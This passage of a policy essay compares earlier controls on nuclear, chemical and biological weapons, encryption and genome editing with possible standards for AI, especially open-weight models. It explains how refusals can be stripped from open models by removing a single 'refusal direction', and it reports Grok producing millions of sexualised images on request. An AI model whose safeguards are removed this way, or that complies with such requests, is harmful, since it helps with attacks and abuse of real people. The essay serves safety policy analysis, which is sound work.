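Iran is roughly in this position. The Shah's government ratified the treaty in 1970, nine years before the revolution overthrew him. Iran has since enriched uranium to nearly the level needed for weapons, though it says its programme is civilian. The United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, and a wider war began with American and Israeli air strikes in February 2026. AP's *Conference at UN to review nuclear nonproliferation treaty fails to reach agreement* (2026) reports that in May Iran still hadn't let inspectors into the bombed sites. Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine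 and exit from NPT* (2026) describes an intense debate in Iran that autumn over what to do next. By late November, bills to leave the treaty were before parliament, and the head of its security committee said it would pass one quickly if the country's leaders decided to leave, according to Kommersant's *Парламент Ирана готов «в кратчайшие сроки» выйти из ДНЯО*.

Iran's long membership in the treaty is some evidence that leaving carries a penalty. But much of that penalty came from air attacks by two countries, and one of them, Israel, has never joined the treaty. The attacks may also have made membership less attractive to Iran, which was still a member when they happened.

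Other factors helped the treaty limit the spread of nuclear weapons. The United States promised to defend West Germany, Japan and South Korea, which gave them less reason to build their own bombs, and in the 1970s it put heavy pressure on South Korea and Taiwan to stop trying. A bomb also requires highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which are difficult to make and which inspectors can measure. Without those advantages, the treaty would probably have achieved much less. The treaty in turn made the pressure easier to apply, because it gave governments an agreed rule and regular information about who might be breaking it.

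The Non-Proliferation Treaty did less to restrain the countries that already had nuclear weapons. SIPRI estimates that there were 12,187 warheads in January 2026, far fewer than at the peak of the Cold War. But the number is likely to start rising, because countries are dismantling old warheads more slowly and deploying new ones faster. New START, the last treaty limiting the American and Russian arsenals, expired in February. In May, the Non-Proliferation Treaty's 191 members ended a review conference without an agreed statement for the third time in a row.

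### Is there a taboo against nuclear use?

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and no treaty accepted by the nuclear powers forbids it outright. The political scientist Nina Tannenwald argued in *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007) that an unwritten rule explains part of this restraint. Fear of retaliation can explain why the United States and the Soviet Union never used nuclear weapons on each other, but it explains less well why the United States didn't use them in Vietnam or against Iraq in 1991, when its enemies had none. Tannenwald studied records of American decisions and concluded that officials had gradually come to see nuclear weapons as unacceptable, even when they might have been useful.

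Sagan and Valentino (2017), in *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, tested whether ordinary Americans share this view. Their survey described an imaginary war with Iran in which the United States could either continue a ground invasion, killing an estimated 20,000 of its soldiers, or drop a nuclear bomb on an Iranian city, killing an estimated 100,000 civilians. As they recount in *Does the Noncombatant Immunity Norm Have Stopping Power?*, 56% preferred the nuclear strike. Other participants read a version in which conventional bombs would kill as many civilians, and 67% preferred the air strike.

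The experiment is strong evidence that American voters wouldn't reliably stop a president who wanted to use the bomb to save soldiers' lives. It is weaker evidence against Tannenwald, because she was mainly explaining the choices of officials, who know more about the likely consequences and would be responsible for them. The 11-point difference between the two groups suggests that the word "nuclear" put some people off, though not nearly enough to count as a taboo. If the restraint is real, it seems to depend on a few leaders and their advisers, and different leaders might not feel it.

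### Chemical weapons

The first modern ban on poison gas came before armies had an effective way to use it. In the Hague Declaration of 1899, governments promised not to fire projectiles whose sole purpose was to spread harmful gas. In April 1915, German troops at Ypres in Belgium opened thousands of cylinders of chlorine and let the wind carry it towards the enemy. This arguably complied with the declaration's wording, since a cylinder isn't a projectile. Both sides soon fired gas shells anyway. By the end of the First World War, gas had killed about 90,000 soldiers and injured roughly a million.

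So a rule made in advance failed at its first real test. The Geneva Protocol of 1925, which came after this disaster, banned the use of chemical and bacteriological weapons in war and had a better record. It was still weak, because countries could keep making and storing the weapons, many reserved the right to retaliate in kind, and no one was responsible for inspections. Italy had ratified the protocol when it used mustard gas in Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936. Japan, which had signed but not ratified it, used gas in China. Iraq used mustard gas and nerve agents against Iran in the 1980s and against the Kurdish town of Halabja in 1988, where they killed thousands of people.

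The main armies in Europe in the Second World War had large stocks of poison gas but didn't use them on the battlefield. (Nazi Germany did use gas to murder prisoners in its camps.) Few people in the 1930s had expected such restraint, and governments had issued millions of gas masks to civilians.

One explanation is that gas isn't a very good weapon. The wind can blow it back, a mask and protective clothing stop much of it, and it contaminates ground that the attacker may want to cross. An enemy with its own stocks can also retaliate with gas. This fits the list of victims, since Ethiopian soldiers, Chinese soldiers, Iranian conscripts and Kurdish villagers mostly lacked good protection, and most couldn't retaliate. On this view, the protocol was like the easy treaties that Downs and colleagues describe, because countries promised to give up something they didn't much want.

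In *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997), Richard Price argued that low military value can't fully explain why gas became taboo. Armies keep plenty of weapons that work only in some situations, and gas doesn't obviously cause more suffering than flamethrowers or shells. Many new weapons provoked outrage at first and then became normal. Price thought gas never did partly because governments had banned it before they had it. When Germany used gas at Ypres in 1915, people could already condemn the attack as breaking a rule. Each later use then counted as a violation that the attacker had to deny or excuse. If he is right, the 1899 declaration did have an effect, even though it didn't prevent the attack at Ypres.

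The war in the Pacific helps test the two explanations because they predict different things there. American planners considered using gas against Japanese troops in caves and tunnels, where it would probably have worked well, and by 1945 Japan had little ability to retaliate. American leaders still didn't approve it. However, many officers had never trained to rely on gas, so military habit may have mattered as much as the rule. It seems likely that the norm and the weapon's limited usefulness reinforced each other, since an army that expects never to use gas has little reason to improve it, which makes the weapon easy to condemn.

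The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, went much further than the protocol. Members may not make or keep chemical weapons. They must declare and destroy any they have, and inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) check that they do. Members declared just over 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents. The United States destroyed the last of these in July 2023, 11 years after the treaty's final deadline.

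The Chemical Weapons Convention is probably the best example of a late rule removing a capability that already existed. Countries were more willing to give up their chemical weapons because they placed little value on them by then, and the United States and the Soviet Union had begun planning to destroy most of theirs before the convention took effect. But the convention required governments to destroy their weapons by set deadlines, and it gave each government some assurance that others were doing the same. Without it, an army might have kept some gas as a precaution.

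Joining the convention did not stop Syria from using chemical weapons. In August 2013, an attack with the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus. The United States threatened air strikes, and Syria then joined the convention and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but not everything it had. International investigators later found that government forces had used sarin again in 2017 and had repeatedly dropped chlorine, an industrial chemical that no country could do without. In 2021, other members suspended Syria's right to vote in the OPCW, a mild punishment. Even so, inspectors had removed most of the stock that Syria declared, so the government could no longer use it in the civil war.

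### The secret Soviet biological programme

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, bans the development, production and storage of biological weapons, but it created no body to inspect for violations. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union helped to write the convention, ratified it, and at about the same time greatly expanded its biological weapons programme. At its height the programme employed tens of thousands of people, many in institutes that were supposedly working on vaccines and other civilian products. They developed weapons from anthrax, plague and smallpox. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The authorities blamed contaminated meat. In 1992 Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted that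 the programme had continued in breach of the convention.

*Our WMD treaties are working* counts the chemical and biological weapons conventions among agreements that have curbed the spread and use of such weapons. This claim is easier to accept for the chemical convention. The United States ended its offensive biological programme in 1969, before the biological convention existed, and the Soviet Union continued its programme after the convention took effect. The biological convention may have discouraged some countries from ever starting a programme, but there is little way to tell.

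Inspection explains some of the difference between the chemical and biological weapons conventions, but a biological weapons programme also leaves less distinctive physical evidence. A country that wants to fight with chemical weapons needs tonnes of them, but someone can grow a dangerous quantity of bacteria from a small sample, using the same fermenters that make vaccines. Inspectors at a Soviet institute might have seen the equipment without knowing what it was for.

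### Strong encryption

The strongest example for sceptics is the American attempt to control encryption, which scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. During the Cold War, the United States treated encryption as a weapon and restricted its export. But by the early 1990s, the main methods had been public for more than a decade, and an ordinary computer could run them.

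In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released a free program called PGP, short for Pretty Good Privacy, which gave anyone with a personal computer encryption that even governments would probably have struggled to break. Copies soon reached other countries over the internet. Federal investigators spent about three years examining whether he had illegally exported a munition, and dropped the case in 1996 without charging him. Meanwhile, supporters got around the export rules by printing PGP's code in a book, which they could lawfully send abroad, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages back into a computer.

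The controls had more effect on companies that sold software openly. For much of the 1990s, an American company could easily export encryption only if it used short keys, typically 40 bits long. A key of k bits has 2^k possible values, so an attacker who tries them all has to test about

2^40 ≈ 1.1 trillion

keys for the export version. With the 128-bit keys that companies could use at home, the number is about 3 × 10^26 times larger. Trying a trillion keys was already practical. In 1995 a French researcher broke a 40-bit session from the export version of the Netscape browser in about eight days, using spare time on roughly 120 computers.

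In the switching formula, PGP made v, the success of someone who switches, close to 1. It was free and at least as strong as anything the export rules kept in the United States. A spy or drug trafficker who cared about secrecy had good reason to switch, while ordinary customers tended to use whatever their browser offered. The controls therefore weakened the security of people who posed little danger and had the least effect on the people the government worried about most. By 1999, researchers at George Washington University had found 805 encryption products from 35 other countries, so American companies were also losing business.

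The controls may have had some value to the government. Many people, including some criminals, don't choose their encryption carefully, so American intelligence agencies could probably read more foreign messages while weak products were common. The agencies have never published enough evidence to show how much this helped. In January 2000 the government dropped most of the restrictions and let companies export products with keys of any length to most countries after a technical review.

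The weakened encryption still remained in software around the world. When a browser connects to a website, the two first agree on a method of encryption. Many websites still supported the old export methods so that very old browsers could connect, and few administrators remembered why those methods were there. In March 2015 researchers announced an attack called FREAK. An attacker on the same network could change the browser's opening message to request an export-grade key. The website replied with one, and because of a bug many browsers accepted it even though they had requested a stronger one. By then, breaking such a key cost about $100 in rented computing. The attacker could then read or change the traffic. More than a third of secure websites initially seemed to be vulnerable.

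Two months later, researchers described a related attack called Logjam, which exploited a flaw in how browsers and websites agreed on an encryption method. It initially affected about 8% of the million most popular websites. The rule had created a weakness for honest users that remained 15 years after the rule ended.

AI safeguards don't usually work like this. When GPT-5.6 Sol refuses to write an exploit, it doesn't leave a hole in anyone's software. A closer comparison is a defender who can't get a model good enough to find existing holes. OpenAI can correct that by approving more defenders, whereas nobody could quickly remove the export methods from millions of servers. But a standard that required developers to build in secret access or a deliberate weakness would risk repeating the mistake of the 1990s.

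### Heritable genome editing

Heritable genome editing means changing the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm so that the resulting person can pass the change on to their children. CRISPR, the tool that made it practical, became available in 2012, and many laboratories soon learned to use it.

In November 2018 He Jiankui, a Chinese scientist, announced the birth of twin girls whose genomes he had edited as embryos. He had recruited couples in which the man had HIV, and had tried to disable a gene called CCR5, which the virus normally uses to enter cells. The medical case was poor, because doctors could already safely prevent the father from passing on the virus. The editing was also imprecise, and nobody could be sure how it would affect the girls. A third edited child was born the following year.

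Chinese guidelines from 2003 already barred clinics from implanting gene-edited human embryos, but they set no clear criminal penalty. In December 2019 a Shenzhen court instead convicted He Jiankui, who had implanted such embryos, of practising medicine illegally, in a case that involved forged ethics documents. It sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan, about $430,000. Two colleagues received lighter sentences. China then changed its criminal law, and since March 2021 someone who implants an edited human embryo can go to prison for up to seven years in the most serious cases.

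Other countries mostly had rules already. A survey published in 2020 found 96 countries with relevant policies. Of these, 75 prohibited using edited embryos to start a pregnancy, five of them with possible exceptions, and none explicitly permitted it. In 2019 the Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov said he wanted to edit embryos to prevent inherited deafness. Russia's health ministry called such work premature, and he hasn't reported any births. No scientist seems to have publicly repeated He Jiankui's experiment with a confirmed birth, although the necessary equipment has become cheaper and better.

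The law probably helped. A scientist who wants to make a gene-edited baby needs a fertility clinic, embryologists and willing parents, and any of them can refuse or report him. If he wants to be famous, he also has to make the work public. He Jiankui worked in secret but planned to announce the result, which is how the authorities learned enough to prosecute him. This safeguard isn't dependable, though, because several foreign scientists knew about his plans beforehand and none of them raised a public alarm.

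The other explanation is that few people have had a good reason to edit embryos. Parents who carry a serious genetic disease can usually have several embryos tested and choose a healthy one without editing. More people would have a reason if editing became safe enough to prevent common diseases or to give children traits their parents wanted.

In 2025 the American company Preventive announced that it had raised about $30 million to study whether embryo editing could be safe. Manhattan Genomics and Bootstrap Bio were also working in the area. Preventive said it wouldn't try to create a baby until research showed this was safe. American law prevents the country's medicines regulator from considering an application for a trial, and according to the Wall Street Journal, Preventive had looked at places where the law might allow the work, including the United Arab Emirates. These companies haven't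 broken the rules by doing research, but they are a better test of the rules than He Jiankui was, because a company that can raise money, hire lawyers and choose its country may be able to change a rule or avoid it without breaking it.

### Which of these conditions hold for AI?

Five conditions seem to explain much of the difference between these cases. Rules worked better when violators needed scarce materials, when others could see what violators were doing, and when few people or governments were able to break the rules. They also worked better when breaking them brought little benefit and when they did little harm to people who followed them. The judgements in the table are rough, and a handful of cases can't show how much each condition matters.

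| Technology | Scarce materials | Visible activity | Capable actors | Usefulness to a violator | Harm done by the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Yes | Mostly, with inspectors | Some dozens of states | High for a threatened state | Fairly low |
| Chemical weapons | Partly | Use is, small-scale production often isn't | Most industrial states | Low against a protected army | Low |
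| Biological weapons | No | Hardly | Many states | Uncertain | Low |
| Strong encryption | No | No | Anyone with a computer | High | High |
| Heritable genome editing | No, but it needs a clinic | Usually only after a birth | Many laboratories | Low so far | Low so far |
| Training a leading AI model | Yes, advanced chips | The data centre is, its purpose isn't | A few companies | Very high | Depends on the rule |
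| Running a published AI model | No | No | Anyone with suitable machines | High | High if it also restricts defenders |

Running a published model looks most like using encryption software. Copying GLM-5.3 costs almost nothing, and a person can use it at home without anyone noticing. A rule that only banned having a copy would probably work as badly as the export controls on PGP did, and security teams would be among those who obeyed it and lost the use of the model.

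Training a new leading model is closer to building a nuclear weapon, at least in what it requires. It takes many advanced chips, which only a few companies can design and manufacture, and a data centre that uses too much electricity to hide easily. But the comparison weakens over time because, as Toner noted, the amount of uranium needed for a bomb has stayed roughly the same for decades, while a given AI ability gets cheaper to train every year.

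AI training is also hard to inspect. An IAEA inspector can measure how far someone has enriched uranium. An inspector outside a data centre can see that it is large, but not whether the machines inside are training a customer-service assistant or a model that writes exploits. Often the same training run produces both, much as some Soviet institutes could make vaccines and weapons with the same equipment. Inspectors would need access to the training records and the finished model, and a treaty without that access might repeat the failure of the biological convention.

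AI's usefulness is the condition least favourable to restricting it. Countries could give up poison gas because they didn't expect to miss it. A company that gives up a more capable model may lose billions in sales, and a government may fear that its rivals will gain a military advantage. The United States persuaded some countries to do without nuclear weapons partly by promising to protect them. A similar arrangement might work for AI if countries that held back could rely on access to other countries' models, but nobody has tried this on a large scale.

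A broad rule burdens honest users more than a narrow one. Encryption controls affected everyone who wanted to buy something or send a private message online. A limit on writing complete exploits affects far fewer people than a limit on reviewing code for mistakes, so it should meet less resistance and do less damage if it proves unnecessary.

AI also differs from encryption in a way that favours late rules. Once PGP was public, its users had most of what they needed, and they could get longer keys by changing a few settings. The one real chance for export controls to stop other people from getting strong encryption had passed by 1991. A far more capable AI model requires another expensive training run, so a rule on training has another chance to work with each new generation of models, as long as training remains too expensive for most people.

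## What can a standard still do when anyone can download the model?

When OpenAI learns of a new way to get past GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards, it can fix the model on its own servers, and every user gets the fixed version. If Z.ai learns of one that works on GLM-5.3, it can publish a fixed version, but anyone with the old version can keep using it. Z.ai can't recall those copies or see what people do with them.

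It can't rely on the model's refusals either. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, showed why they are so easy to remove. As a model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers that represent it. The researchers averaged these lists over harmful requests and over harmless ones, and subtracted one average from the other. The result, scaled to length one, is a direction r that is closely tied to refusing. They then replaced each internal list x with

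x − (x·r)r

which deletes the part of x that points along r. In 13 open models with up to 72 billion parameters, this stopped most refusals and did little harm to the models' other skills. Anyone with the weights can make the change permanent without any harmful training data.

A standard for open-weight models therefore has to apply before release, or cover the companies that distribute and run the model, the materials an attacker needs, or the misuse itself.

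### Taking the knowledge out before release

A model that never learned about a dangerous subject can't provide that knowledge when someone removes its refusals. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Deep Ignorance* by training several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Some models learned from ordinary data, and others from data without material related to biological threats.

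The filter first searched each document for terms that rarely appear outside discussions of dangerous biology. It then used a small language model to classify documents with at least two such terms as ones to keep or remove. The filtering used less than 1% of the total training computation.

The filtered models scored close to chance on questions about dangerous biology, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. They then tried to put the missing knowledge back by training the models further on biothreat texts. The filtering held up for 10,000 training steps and about 300 million tokens, over ten times as long as earlier safeguards that developers add after the main training.

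Those 300 million tokens are about 1/1,800 of the models' original training data. The experiment shows that filtering resists fairly cheap tampering, which is enough to stop many small groups. A state laboratory with the removed texts and far more computing power might still restore the knowledge.

An attacker could also get round the filter more easily by giving the model scientific papers and asking it to explain them. The filtered models could still use dangerous information when the researchers supplied it, as a search tool might. The attacker would have to find the right papers, so the filter still removes some of the help that a beginner would most need. The models were small and most of the tests used multiple-choice questions, so the results may not fully carry over to a much larger model helping someone in a laboratory.

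Filtering should work less well for cyber attacks. Knowledge of how to make a particular pathogen is a small, fairly separate part of biology, and a model can explain photosynthesis without it. But a model that is good at finding mistakes in code will also find many of the mistakes that attackers use, even if it has never seen an exploit.

In October 2026, Moonshot AI tried to filter cyber skills out of Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model of roughly 3 trillion parameters. According to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*, the company found hacking material in its mid-training texts and reinforcement-learning tasks. It removed this material and kept general programming material. On Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, the filtered model scored 81.0%, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these measures.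 The Indian Express reports that nobody has independently verified the results and that the filtered model still did better than its predecessor.

In the switching formula, v would be about 0.9 for an attacker who used the filtered model instead of the unfiltered one. That is a small loss, and it might be smaller for an attacker who retries. If the model had an 81% chance of success on every task, at least one of two independent attempts would succeed 96% of the time, but if it always fails the same 19% of tasks, retrying won't help. The score alone doesn't show which case is closer to the truth, or how quickly further training on exploits would restore the lost skill.

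OpenAI used a more demanding kind of test before it published its gpt-oss models in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI trained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible at dangerous biology and hacking, because an attacker could do the same. The altered model was still weaker than OpenAI's closed model o3, and it was at most slightly better at biology than other open models. A standard could require this test of every developer that plans to publish weights. It would have to allow for attackers who have more time and better methods than the testers, and who will keep improving those methods after the release.

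### A release rule that moves with the frontier

Moonshot also announced that it aims not to publish future weights that "would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This rule would keep Moonshot from being the first source of a new hacking ability. That could matter a great deal if a Chinese company overtook OpenAI and Anthropic, because defenders would then get no warning from an earlier, restricted model.

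The rule currently requires little. Open models are some months behind the best closed ones on most cyber tests, so Moonshot could publish the strongest model it can build and still comply. The rule also has no ceiling, because its post-AI baseline rises every time a leading company improves its models.

Lyptus Research estimates that the length of cyber tasks that models can handle doubles every 5.7 months. If this trend continues, the permitted level could rise that fast.

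| Release rule | Longest task allowed now | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further than the frontier | 1 | 4.3 | 18.5 |
| One year behind the frontier | 0.2 | 1 | 4.3 |
| No further than today's frontier | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Under Moonshot's rule, someone could in two years download a model that handles tasks 18 times longer than any model can manage now. A rule requiring a one-year delay would eventually allow the same model, but defenders would first have a year with the closed versions. Only a fixed ceiling would keep the model off the internet, and a company that adopted one when others didn't would soon have a product that few people wanted.

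The standard's effect also depends on what counts as the frontier. If the frontier includes GPT-6 Cyber, which only vetted customers can use, then OpenAI's restricted model raises the level of capability that Moonshot is allowed to release to everyone. Most attackers would gain a great deal from such a release even though it didn't extend the frontier. It would be safer to compare a new open model with what the public can already download, because nobody can withdraw those abilities.

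An overall score can also hide a dangerous strength. GLM-5.3 was behind the leaders on Barry's broad index but close to Mythos Preview at exploiting Chrome. A developer that compared only average scores could conclude that its model was well behind and publish it, even if it was the best in the world at writing exploits. So the rule would need to cover each stage of an attack separately.

### Hosting sites and cloud companies

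Most people get a model from a well-known website, and these sites can refuse to host it, but that doesn't remove existing copies. In August 2024 the company Runway took down the page where many people had downloaded Stable Diffusion 1.5, a popular image model, and other users posted copies elsewhere.

Removing a model or add-on from a site can still affect people who don't know where else to look. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) found nearly 35,000 downloadable add-ons that made image models produce pictures of particular people. Users had downloaded them almost 15 million times, and 96% of the identifiable people they depicted were women. Most of the add-ons were on one site, Civitai, so its rules affect much of the supply. Civitai banned content depicting real people in May 2025, under pressure from its payment processors.

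Cloud companies could restrain users of the largest models, because few criminals own the hardware to run them. Even when compressed fairly heavily, to half a byte per parameter, the weights of a 3-trillion-parameter model fill 1.5 terabytes. An Nvidia H200, a common chip for running AI, has 0.141 terabytes of memory, so holding the model takes at least eleven of them. A rule could require companies that rent out such systems to check their customers' identities and respond to reports of abuse.

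This would do little about small models, which run on a home computer and are also improving. It also raises a difficult privacy question. A company that offers Kimi as a ready-made service can watch for attacks in the requests it receives, but one that rents out bare machines usually can't see what its customers run, and many honest businesses choose bare machines for that reason.

Researchers have begun to study the role of distributors in a disaster. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee et al., 2026) examines how specific mistakes by distributors, developers and governments could contribute to an attack.

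### China's draft export controls

Since Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek are all Chinese, the most important rules on publishing strong models could come from Beijing. On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the country's export control list. Xinhua's *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (2026) reports that the draft would ban exports of technology for using AI to generate and vary malicious code. Exporters would need a licence for technology that helps AI discover vulnerabilities. The commerce ministry said that "non-state actors" or malicious organisations might otherwise obtain such tools.

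The draft also covers the core technology of large models, including their weights. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that a model would need a licence if it met any one of three conditions:

- its training took at least 10^26 arithmetic operations
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters
- it is among the world's top ten on measures such as performance, safety or how heavily it is used

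ChinaTalk found no Chinese model that met the first condition, because the largest training runs had used about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the limit. Four Chinese models, including Kimi K3, met the second, and more are likely to follow. Alibaba plans models of 5 to 10 trillion parameters, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026).

Kimi K3.1 Pro is large enough to need a licence, but the draft would probably not have stopped its release. Developers that publish their models openly would get licences automatically and almost immediately after applying, and technology that is already public would not need one. Since 16 October, exporters have had to register the listed technologies before sending them abroad. Within a week, DeepSeek and MiniMax had both registered and completed open releases and overseas licensing, according to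 a state media account cited in ITHome's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*.

The ban on malicious code may not cover general models either. The law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, in *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), explains that classification will depend on technical measures and on what a system is designed to do. The conditions concern sensitive targets such as critical infrastructure, defence and government systems. The ban would presumably cover a program built to attack power stations, but it might not cover a programming assistant that can also write exploits, even though the assistant could be more useful to an attacker.

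The draft makes more sense as a way to protect Chinese companies' secrets than as a safety rule, and ChinaTalk interprets the rules on leading models this way. A company would need approval to sell weights privately to a foreign customer, but would get it automatically for a free public release. That would be backwards for a safety rule, because a company knows who its customer is but can't know who downloads a public model. The exemption for public technology also gives developers a reason to publish large models before the rules become final.

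Foreigners could also keep using a restricted model that stays on its Chinese developer's servers. That exemption is easier to defend on safety grounds because the developer can monitor users and cut them off, though the exemption alone doesn't require it to do either.

The registration system may matter more than the first set of licences. The government learns from it which models are about to leave the country. Officials could later decide to delay some of them, and companies would already be used to asking. But the ministry also promises, in answers reproduced by ITHome, to remove technologies from the list when they are no longer advanced. An exploit-writing model could still do damage after that point, so a list maintained this way would have the same weakness as Moonshot's release rule.

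### Screening DNA orders

A person who wants to make a virus or a toxin from its genetic sequence usually has to buy DNA from a manufacturer. Many manufacturers compare each order with known dangerous sequences. This check works no matter which AI model the customer used, if any.

AI can make the comparison harder. A protein is a chain of smaller units, and different chains can fold into similar shapes and do similar things. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues tested whether someone could exploit this with AI design tools in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Science, 2025). They started with 72 dangerous proteins, such as toxins and parts of viruses, and used openly available tools to design more than 70,000 variants with different sequences that should keep the original shape. They then ran the variants through four screening programs.

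The programs caught nearly all of the original proteins, but some missed many of the variants, and one flagged only 23% of them. The researchers privately told the software makers and DNA companies about these misses and worked with them on fixes before publishing. After the fixes, the programs flagged an average of 72% of all the variants and 97% of those that seemed most likely to work.

The remaining 3% matters less than it may seem if companies respond to alarms. Suppose an attacker orders one promising variant after another, and each has a 3% chance of getting through. On average, he would set off

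0.97 / 0.03 ≈ 32

alarms before his first success. If each order goes to a different company and the companies don't share their suspicions, he may get away with it. A variant that slips through might also be useless. The researchers never made any of the proteins, and a computer's prediction that a toxin works can be wrong.

Screening has a more basic weakness, which doesn't involve AI. In an experiment described in 2024, Rey Edison and colleagues at MIT ordered pieces of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 companies, with the FBI's knowledge, using simple disguises such as splitting the sequence. Thirty-six of the companies sent the pieces. This suggests that an attacker would hardly need a protein design tool to get past screening.

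The rules on screening orders for synthetic genes still have gaps. Members of the main industry group make most of the world's synthetic genes, and they screen orders voluntarily. A 2024 American framework required federally funded scientists to buy only from companies that screen, but it didn't apply to private buyers. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to replace it within 90 days, and they missed the deadline. The European Commission proposed mandatory screening in December 2025, and two American senators introduced a bill in early 2026 that would require it in the United States. Neither proposal seems to be in force yet.

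A legal requirement for DNA suppliers to screen orders would help more than most AI rules introduced after a capability exists, since it would apply to a limited number of identifiable companies and place little burden on honest customers. It would become less effective if laboratories bought desktop machines that make long pieces of DNA. A rule could require these machines to run the same checks, but their owners would have more opportunity to tamper with them.

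### Sexual deepfakes

A sexual deepfake is a realistic sexual image or video of a real person, made with AI and usually without consent. The ability to make them has been public since at least 2022, when Stability AI and its partners released Stable Diffusion. Later that year, Stability AI removed most explicit images from the training data for version 2.0. The filtering came too late because version 1.5 was already good enough for making deepfakes. Many users kept using it or trained explicit material back into newer models.

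Governments have therefore concentrated on the people who make and spread the images, the tools they use and the platforms that carry them. America's Take It Down Act, signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of someone without consent, including AI fakes, or to threaten to do so. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the victim is a child. Since May 2026, platforms have also had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person it shows. The Federal Trade Commission can sue platforms that don't comply.

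An experiment from before the law suggests that the duty on platforms could make a large difference. Qiwei, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media*, posted 50 AI-generated nude images of invented people on X. They reported half under X's own rule against non-consensual nudity and half as breaches of copyright, which American law gives platforms a strong reason to act on. X removed all 25 images reported for copyright within 25 hours, but had removed none of the others after three weeks. Both groups of images were equally easy to make and find, so the difference came from the law behind the complaint.

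Civil-liberties groups warned that the Act does little to protect against false complaints, and a platform with 48 hours to decide may delete lawful pictures to be safe.

Prosecutors have begun to use the criminal part of the Act. James Strahler, from Ohio, pleaded guilty in 2026 in what prosecutors called the first conviction under it. It is hard to judge deterrence from one case, and there is no good evidence yet that the Act has reduced the number of deepfakes.

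The European Union has gone further and banned the tools. From 2 December 2026, its AI Act prohibits AI systems for making sexual images of children or intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban also covers systems whose providers haven't taken reasonable measures to prevent this use. Companies risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. It is too early to measure the effect.

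Earlier action against such tools had some success. In 2024, San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 websites that "undress" people in photographs. The sites had received about 200 million visits in six months. By mid-2025, ten of them were offline or no longer available in California. New sites can appear quickly, but each needs a host, a way to take payments and an audience.

The Grok scandal shows why one company's safeguards matter even when anyone can download a model. From late December 2025, users of X asked its chatbot Grok to undress people in photographs, and it often complied. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, of which some 23,000 seemed to show children. "Sexualised" included pictures of people in revealing clothes as well as nudity. Anyone who wanted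 such pictures could already have downloaded a model, but most of these users evidently hadn't bothered until a popular product let them do it by typing a sentence. This suggests that s in the switching formula must have been far below 1.

Laws against the act haven't stopped more determined people. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds child sexual abuse images online, identified 3,440 AI-generated videos of such abuse in 2025, up from 13 in 2024. Possessing this material has long been a serious crime in many countries. Some of the increase came from better video models, some of them open, and the law couldn't make those models less capable.

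### Why biology, hacking and imagery need different rules

| | Dangerous biology | Hacking | Sexual deepfakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering training data | Promising, because the knowledge is fairly separate | Weak, because general programming skill remains | Too late for still images |
| Hosting sites and clouds | Useful for large models | Useful for large models | Useful against casual users |
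| Physical materials | DNA, equipment and laboratory skill | None | None |
| Action after misuse | Too late to prevent deaths | Repairs and blocking limit the damage | Removal and prosecution help victims |

A successful biological attack could kill thousands of people before the police know who is responsible, so a standard has to prevent almost every attack. There are good opportunities to do this, because an attacker needs knowledge that developers can filter out and materials that companies can refuse to sell.

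Nobody can stop every deepfake, but each image is a separate harm, so a law that prevented nine in ten would still spare most of the victims.

Hacking is the hardest of the three to control. An attacker needs no materials, and filters remove little of the skill he needs. A rule can still provide time before a model is published, but much of the protection has to come from people who repair and defend computers.

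### What limits on open models would cost

The strongest argument against restricting open models concerns research. The experiments on refusals and on filtering both required access to the weights. OpenAI and Anthropic can study their own models this way, but an outsider who suspects a company's safeguards are weak can test them only in the ways the company allows.

Open models also push prices down. *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) estimates that customers would save about $25 billion a year if they used open models wherever these were good enough and cheaper. That figure covers the possible savings from all open models, so limiting only the few that are best at hacking would cost much less, unless the limit discouraged companies from publishing open models at all.

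People outside the United States have a further reason to want weights they can keep. According to KSL's *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*, the American government asked Anthropic in June 2026 to bar foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It later lifted the restriction. A Brazilian hospital that depended on one of these models could have lost access through no fault of its own, which could not happen with a model it had downloaded.

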